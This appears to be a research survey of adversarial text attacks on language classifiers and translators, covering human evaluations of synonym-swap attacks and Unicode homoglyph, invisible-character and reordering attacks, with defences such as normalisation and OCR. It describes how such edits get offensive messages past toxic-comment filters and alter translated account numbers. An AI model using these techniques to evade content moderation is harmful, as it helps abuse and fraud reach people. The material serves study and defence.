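Readers suspected that 60.33% of the altered reviews were a computer's work, almost three times the rate for the originals. They suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear. In the reviews they suspected, they could identify 45% of the altered words. Readers found reviews with more altered words more suspicious and less clear, but the number of changes had no measurable effect on whether they chose the right sentiment.

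The results on grammar are harder to trust. The researchers report that readers were less likely to suspect a text if they had noticed grammatical errors in it (44.6%) than if they had not (73.0%), and conclude that grammar does not explain suspicion. But they had asked readers whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. If the researchers counted "yes" as reporting an error, the two percentages are swapped.

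This would also explain other oddities. According to the published figures, when readers saw only the altered texts, they found errors in 23.7% of BERT-Attack's, the lowest share for any attack. When they saw both versions, they said BERT-Attack had added errors to 55.4% of its texts, the highest share. CLARE's figures show the reverse, with 53.8% and 16.4%.

### Keeping the label and losing the meaning

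In one film review from the study by Mozes and colleagues, famous actors appear in "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", which changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. Although the new phrase means the opposite, readers gave the altered review the lowest possible sentiment rating, 1.0, and rated its naturalness 4.0 out of 5. The rest of the review presumably made the reviewer's opinion clear.

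Most reviews give several reasons for their sentiment, so readers can miss or misread one and still correctly label the review positive or negative. An altered text therefore usually has to lose much of its meaning before readers label it differently. A question about meaning, however, covers every claim in the text, so a single reversed word can change the answer.

The results for TextFooler fit this pattern. The ratings use different scales, so the last column of the table converts each one to a percentage, where 0% is the lowest possible rating and 100% is the highest.

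| Study | What readers judged | Result for TextFooler | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Label of one-sentence reviews | 92% the same | – |
| Mozes and colleagues | Sentiment of full reviews | 93% the same | – |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Sentiment of short reviews | 85.9% correct (88.8% on originals) | – |
| Jin and colleagues | Similarity of the two texts | 0.91 of 1 | 91% |
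| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 of 5 | 57% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the altered text preserves the meaning | 2.47 of 4 | 49% |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one swap preserves the meaning | 3.47 of 7 | 41% |

The three studies that asked about labels agree fairly well with each other, as do the three that asked whether meaning was preserved. The 91% in Jin and colleagues' study comes from the similarity question that Morris and colleagues had criticised and that Hauser and colleagues also criticise.

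The wording of the question does not explain every difference between studies. All three of the following studies asked about sentiment, yet BAE's texts kept their label for 84 to 85% of readers in Garg and Ramakrishnan's study, 82% in the study by Mozes and colleagues, and only 55.4% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Length may explain part of the gap between the last two, because Mozes and colleagues used complete film reviews, in which one reversed opinion matters less than in the survey's reviews of at most 50 words. The gap between the survey and Garg and Ramakrishnan's study is harder to explain and is too large to be due to chance.

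### Human checks in newer work

Most of the recent human evaluations are small and accompany a new attack. For *Q-FAKER* (2025), an attack that needs no queries to the target, four people judged the labels, meaning and naturalness of the altered sentences, and the researchers report that it preserves the original meaning well. *SSCAE* (2024) had students label texts altered by several attacks. TextFooler's texts kept their label in 83.4% of cases on one collection and 74.2% on another, and BAE's in 84.8% and 75.3%. A text counted as correct if most of the students chose the right class, which hides individual mistakes. That may be one reason why BAE looks so much better here than in the survey of 378 readers.

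*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a paraphrasing model trained to fool a classifier of financial news. In a small check with human readers, 59% of the trained model's successful texts kept their original label, compared with 50% for the strongest rival attack and 100% for the model before training. Training raised the success rate about eightfold, but if the sample is representative, the number of successful texts that kept their original label rose only about 4.7-fold (8 × 0.59).

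In the 2024 CheckThat! competition, entrants had to change a classifier's answer without changing the message. Annotators sorted the altered texts into those that kept their meaning, changed it or made no sense. According to *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), only 11% of one team's texts kept their meaning. In the team's own analysis of a sample, about 15% of the successful changes fully kept the meaning. The team objects that the texts averaged six sentences, so most of a message could survive a damaged sentence. Whether this objection holds again depends on whether one judges the whole text or only the change.

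In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), linguists compared two altered versions of each of 199 short texts. They judged separately which version better preserved the meaning and which looked more authentic. The instructions warned that these might be different versions. In one example, "save" sounds more natural than "knock" as a replacement for "destroy", but it reverses the meaning.

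For machine translation, *Vision-fused Attack* (2024) recruited 105 people to read 20 altered texts. Participants first judged whether the changes affected understanding, then compared only the texts that passed this test with the originals. The paper's attack ranked second of six on understanding and first on matching the original. Excluding the texts that failed the first test probably makes the scores favour attacks that leave a readable sentence.

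The most favourable figure comes from a different kind of text, the instructions given to language models. *PromptRobust* (2023) tested models on altered instructions, and five volunteers judged whether 100 of these still meant the same as the originals. They accepted at least 85% for each type of attack they checked. The researchers had adjusted the word attacks beforehand to keep the meaning close. Readers can also usually guess the purpose of an instruction such as "decide whether this review is positive" despite an awkward word.

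### Whether an attack has to go unnoticed

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an altered text is no real threat if readers misunderstand it or suspect a computer altered it. In their example, an attack replaced a famous name in a fake news story with "Donald Hobo". The story got past a fake-news detector, but nobody would believe it. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* likewise calls it "necessary" that people cannot easily notice the changes.

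Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, disagree that the changes must go unnoticed. They consider someone who wants to post an insult on a site that filters offensive messages. The attacker has to get past the filter and still convey the insult, but it doesn't matter if the reader notices the trick. Their example of a real-world attack has a space in the middle of a swear word and "peace peace peace" at the end. The message is obviously altered but just as rude. When the researchers ran PWWS on the same sentence, it replaced "place" with "topographic" and "toaster" with "wassailer". These substitutions were meant to disguise the change, but they ruined the sentence.

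Chen and colleagues rank an attacker's goals. The most important are fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries. Making few changes and writing well matter less, and an attacker should give them up if they conflict with the first three. The researchers separate security from other uses of altered texts, such as adversarial training, where small changes and good quality matter because the texts become training data.

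Both sides agree that an altered text must still carry the attacker's message. They disagree about whether the reader's suspicion defeats the attack, which depends on whether the attacker has to deceive the reader or only reach them. A threat or an insult works even if the reader notices the altered spelling, but a phishing email fails once the reader doubts that the bank wrote it. Chen and colleagues concede that fluent spam and fake news get a better response. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that the right criteria depend on the use and the threat, and ask researchers to state which systems they have in mind. Their general claim holds for attacks that rely on deception, but it is too broad to cover abuse.

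A human moderator makes little difference here. An altered insult that is still clear to its target is also clear to a moderator, who will remove it whether or not it looks natural. A natural style would help only a text whose harm the moderator cannot see.

Chen and colleagues tested their position on security tasks with a simple method that alters spelling and adds distracting words. It fooled a classifier of hateful and offensive tweets on 72.4% of the texts, using an average of 18.5 queries, while TextFooler succeeded on 10.4% with an average of 78.5. DeepWordBug, an older attack that also alters characters, reached 85.4% at its stronger setting. On one collection of spam emails, however, the simple method succeeded on only 1.1% of the texts, and no attack in the comparison succeeded on more than 2.2%.

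## Characters that look the same or do not show

In a few attacks, the altered text looks the same on screen as the original, so a reader cannot notice the change and become suspicious. This is possible because a computer stores text as numbers, and different numbers can produce the same image.

### Two letters that look like "a"

Almost all modern text uses Unicode, a standard that gives every character a number called a code point. The Latin "a" of English is number 97, and the Cyrillic "а" of Russian is number 1072. A program displays, or renders, text by looking up each code point, carrying out the instructions of any control characters, and drawing the shapes from the chosen font (Boucher, 2024, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*). Most fonts draw the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" identically. Characters that look the same, or nearly so, but have different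 code points are called homoglyphs, and *Data interference* (2025) notes that they can disrupt both machine translation and hate-speech detection.

A machine translator receives only the numeric codes of characters, so letters that look the same can be different inputs. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google Translate rendered "paypal" in Russian as "PayPal", but output the Russian word for "father" when the Latin "a" was replaced with its Cyrillic lookalike.

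Swapping a character for a homoglyph changes the text file but not what the screen shows. The limit on pixel changes, by contrast, allowed differences too small for an image file to record.

### Four kinds of hidden edit

Boucher and colleagues studied four ways in which the stored text can differ from the displayed text:

- **Invisible characters** have a code point but take up no space on the screen.
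- **Homoglyphs** replace a character with one that looks like it.
- **Reorderings** use the control characters that let Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left, appear in the same line as English. The stored order of the characters then differs from the displayed order.
- **Deletions** add characters to the stored text, each followed by a backspace that removes it from the display.

In one of their examples, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234", but the digits are stored in reverse order, so the French translation contained account 4321. As with "sieht" and "zieht", the translation is correct for the text the system received.

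Deletions are hard to use in practice because most systems do not copy deleted characters to the clipboard. Deletions also display as intended only in some settings, according to *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, the website that accompanies the paper.

The attack needs no gradients. It starts with 32 random sets of edits, combines and changes them for up to ten rounds, and keeps the set that does the most damage. The researchers allowed up to five edits per text, each of which was one invisible character, one replaced letter, one deleted character or one pair of swapped characters. A swap adds ten control characters to the stored text, so it changes the input much more than the other edits do.

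### One edit and three edits

Boucher and colleagues conclude that a single edit can significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and three edits make most models useless. They report most of the average scores in charts, but also show what happened to one English sentence, "And I think about my father", in an English-to-French translation model published by Facebook. The English translations of its output below are approximate.

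| Invisible characters | BLEU | Output, in English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father. |
| 1 | 19.3 | And I think it's the end of the line for my father. |
| 2 | 12.4 | I think that the worry about my body fat worries her. |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another person's soul. |
| 5 | 0.9 | "And", repeated dozens of times |

The first two errors apparently occurred because the translator treated the pieces of a split word as separate words. The single invisible character fell after the "a" in "about", and the French output contains "bout". When two characters were inserted, one split "father" into "fat" and "her". BLEU falls steeply for any change to so short a sentence, but these translations are clearly wrong regardless of their scores.

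The researchers also attacked classifiers. IBM's toxic-comment classifier lost up to 75% of its performance on 250 toxic comments. In other tests the attack aimed for a particular label:

| Task | Highest success rate with five edits |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 80.0% |
| Finding names in a text | 90.2% |
| Recognising emotions | 79.2% |

The baseline success rate in the entailment test was about 33% without any edits, because the attack aimed for each of the three labels in turn, including the correct one. An attack on the names test counted as successful if a single fragment of the text received the chosen label, which is a lenient rule.

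Unlike TextFooler, this attack works almost as well without the classifier's score for each label. In the entailment test, its success rate with five edits was 80.0% with the scores and 79.6% with only the classifier's chosen label.

Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier or on the models for names and emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' tokenisers, which split text into words or fragments, discard such characters, or that the training data already contained them.

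The attacks also worked on commercial systems, though cost limited the tests to 20 sentences each for Google Translate and Microsoft's translation service, and 50 comments for Google's Perspective. Performance fell as edits increased, and sentences altered to harm one translator also harmed the other. Before the researchers reported the problem, Google's search engine returned about 990 million results for "The meaning of life", but none for the same phrase with 250 invisible characters in it.

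*Fall of Giants* (2021) examines invisible characters and commercial text services, and notes that criminals used such characters in phishing emails in 2018.

### What people can read and models cannot

Boucher and colleagues report no test with readers. They identified invisible characters by checking a single font and took their homoglyphs from Unicode Consortium lists, one of which covers characters that people are likely to confuse even if the shapes are not quite identical. Strings that display identically don't need to be tested for a change in meaning, because the reader sees the same text. But another font may draw a character that was invisible in the one they checked, and some homoglyphs differ slightly, so whether readers would notice the change depends on how the text is displayed.

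In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) tested readers on letters that are visibly odd but still legible, as in "Ĉôffêê". Their program replaces each character, with a chosen probability, with a look-alike drawn from three sets. The easy set adds one accent to each English letter. The second contains characters that Unicode describes as versions of the same letter. The third contains characters that look similar as images, even if they are different letters.

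Six people with native or near-native English retyped altered sentences in ordinary letters. They restored 75% of the sentences from the easy set perfectly. They also made mistakes when copying unaltered sentences, and copied 72.5% of those perfectly. Even when the program used the harder sets and replaced each character with a probability of 80%, they got at least 93% of the characters right on average.

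Models did much worse on the second set. When 10% of the characters changed, a system that converts spelling into pronunciation lost 40% of its performance. When 40% changed, three programs that label parts of speech all fell below 60% of their original scores. A toxic-comment classifier lost only 30% when 90% of the characters changed, but that figure understates the damage. Random guessing scores 0.5 on the scale used and a perfect classifier scores 1, so the loss could hardly have exceeded half.

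The people and the models did different tasks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but comparing the two sets within each group is more informative. People found the easy set much easier to read than the second set, while the models' scores fell by almost the same amount on both. For a model that learns each character separately, an accented "a" may be no closer to "a" than a completely different symbol is.

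### Cleaning the text first

A developer can convert suspicious characters to ordinary ones before the text reaches the model. Unicode defines a procedure for this, called normalisation, based on two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different ways to store the same character, such as "é" as one code point or as "e" followed by a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants like the single character "ﬁ" and the two letters "fi". With either kind, a program can store letters and accents combined or separated, which gives four normal forms.

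None of the four Unicode normalization forms turns a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters. Converting one to the other requires a separate table of look-alikes. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) describes a plagiarism detector that uses Unicode's list of confusable characters for this.

Eger and colleagues tried a simpler rule that replaces every character outside the English alphabet and punctuation with the English character whose image is most similar. This restored performance almost completely on their easy set. It slightly reduced performance on unaltered English text, because such text contains some foreign characters. On the second set, combining adversarial training with character vectors based on images worked better for most tasks. This combination improved part-of-speech tagging by about 20 percentage points when half of the characters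 were changed.

The same rule would corrupt Russian text by turning words like "сор" ("litter") into the English word "cop". A multilingual system must identify a word's language before choosing the alphabet. Some invisible characters are also necessary. Persian spelling uses one inside words, and another joins several emojis into one. The website for *Bad Characters* warns that a defence suited to English may not suit a multilingual search engine.

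### Reading the text as an image

Boucher and colleagues also proposed a defence that needs no table. A program draws the text as an image, reads it back with optical character recognition (software that turns pictures of text into text), and passes the result to the model. The hidden differences disappear because the image does not contain them. In their tests, this stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the translator's BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the recognition software makes mistakes. The researchers had created the altered sentences to fool the translator without the defence, so the tests did not show how well the defence would withstand an attack designed against it.

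In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that adds up to five small accents or similar marks to a sentence. The marks are visible, but readers can usually ignore them. The table also includes a translator that reads images of text directly.

| System | Measure | Unaltered text | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition software, then English–French translator | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
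| Recognition software, then toxic-comment classifier | Accuracy | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| German–English translator that reads images | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |

The researchers then surveyed 194 people. On six sentences that the classifier had mislabelled, 93.8% to 99.0% of respondents chose the correct label. Between 93.3% and 97.9% retyped sentences correctly without the marks, though some wrote "tube" for "tub". The researchers picked short sentences by hand and did not show people the unmarked versions, so the survey cannot measure how many of the mistakes the marks caused.

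One recommended defense is to delete separately stored accents before the model reads the text. This works for English, but German can store the two dots of "schön" ("beautiful") as a separate mark, and deleting it leaves "schon" ("already"). For languages that need their accents, the suggested alternative is adversarial training, though a model may then learn to read characters that people cannot.

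### Models and tokenisers in 2025 and 2026

Tokenisers treat homoglyphs as different characters because their codes differ, according to *Hijacking Text Heritage*. Large language models can often work out the text anyway. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted several invisible characters for every visible one, and many models still performed well.

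*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the most popular language models recognise many homoglyphs but still miss some that people read easily. This evidence comes from asking models about individual characters, which is a different task from understanding a sentence with one odd character in it. The results for large models may also not apply to smaller classifiers and translators like those that failed in 2021.

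### What an invisible edit reveals about a model

An edit that leaves the displayed text unchanged exactly meets the original definition of an adversarial example. A person who sees the same text will give it the same label and meaning, so no similarity threshold or survey is needed to check that the edit preserved them. Studies of synonym substitution never established this with the same certainty.

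However, an edit that looks small to the reader can substantially change the model's input. Replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one can turn a familiar word into an unknown one or split it into unfamiliar fragments. The translator that produced "body fat" had in effect received "fat her". In the panda picture, by contrast, the numbers that the network received had hardly changed, so its error showed that it had learned to treat nearly identical inputs differently. The translator's error reflects how the system prepares its input more than how well the model handles language. A filter in front of the model can often prevent such errors, but no comparable filter exists for synonyms.

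The model still matters, though. A person who read "fat her" in that sentence would probably guess "father" from context, and the large models that Zhuo and colleagues tested seem able to make similar corrections. Invisible characters therefore test some of the same skills as Belinkov and Bisk's typing errors, but they leave no doubt that people can read the altered text.
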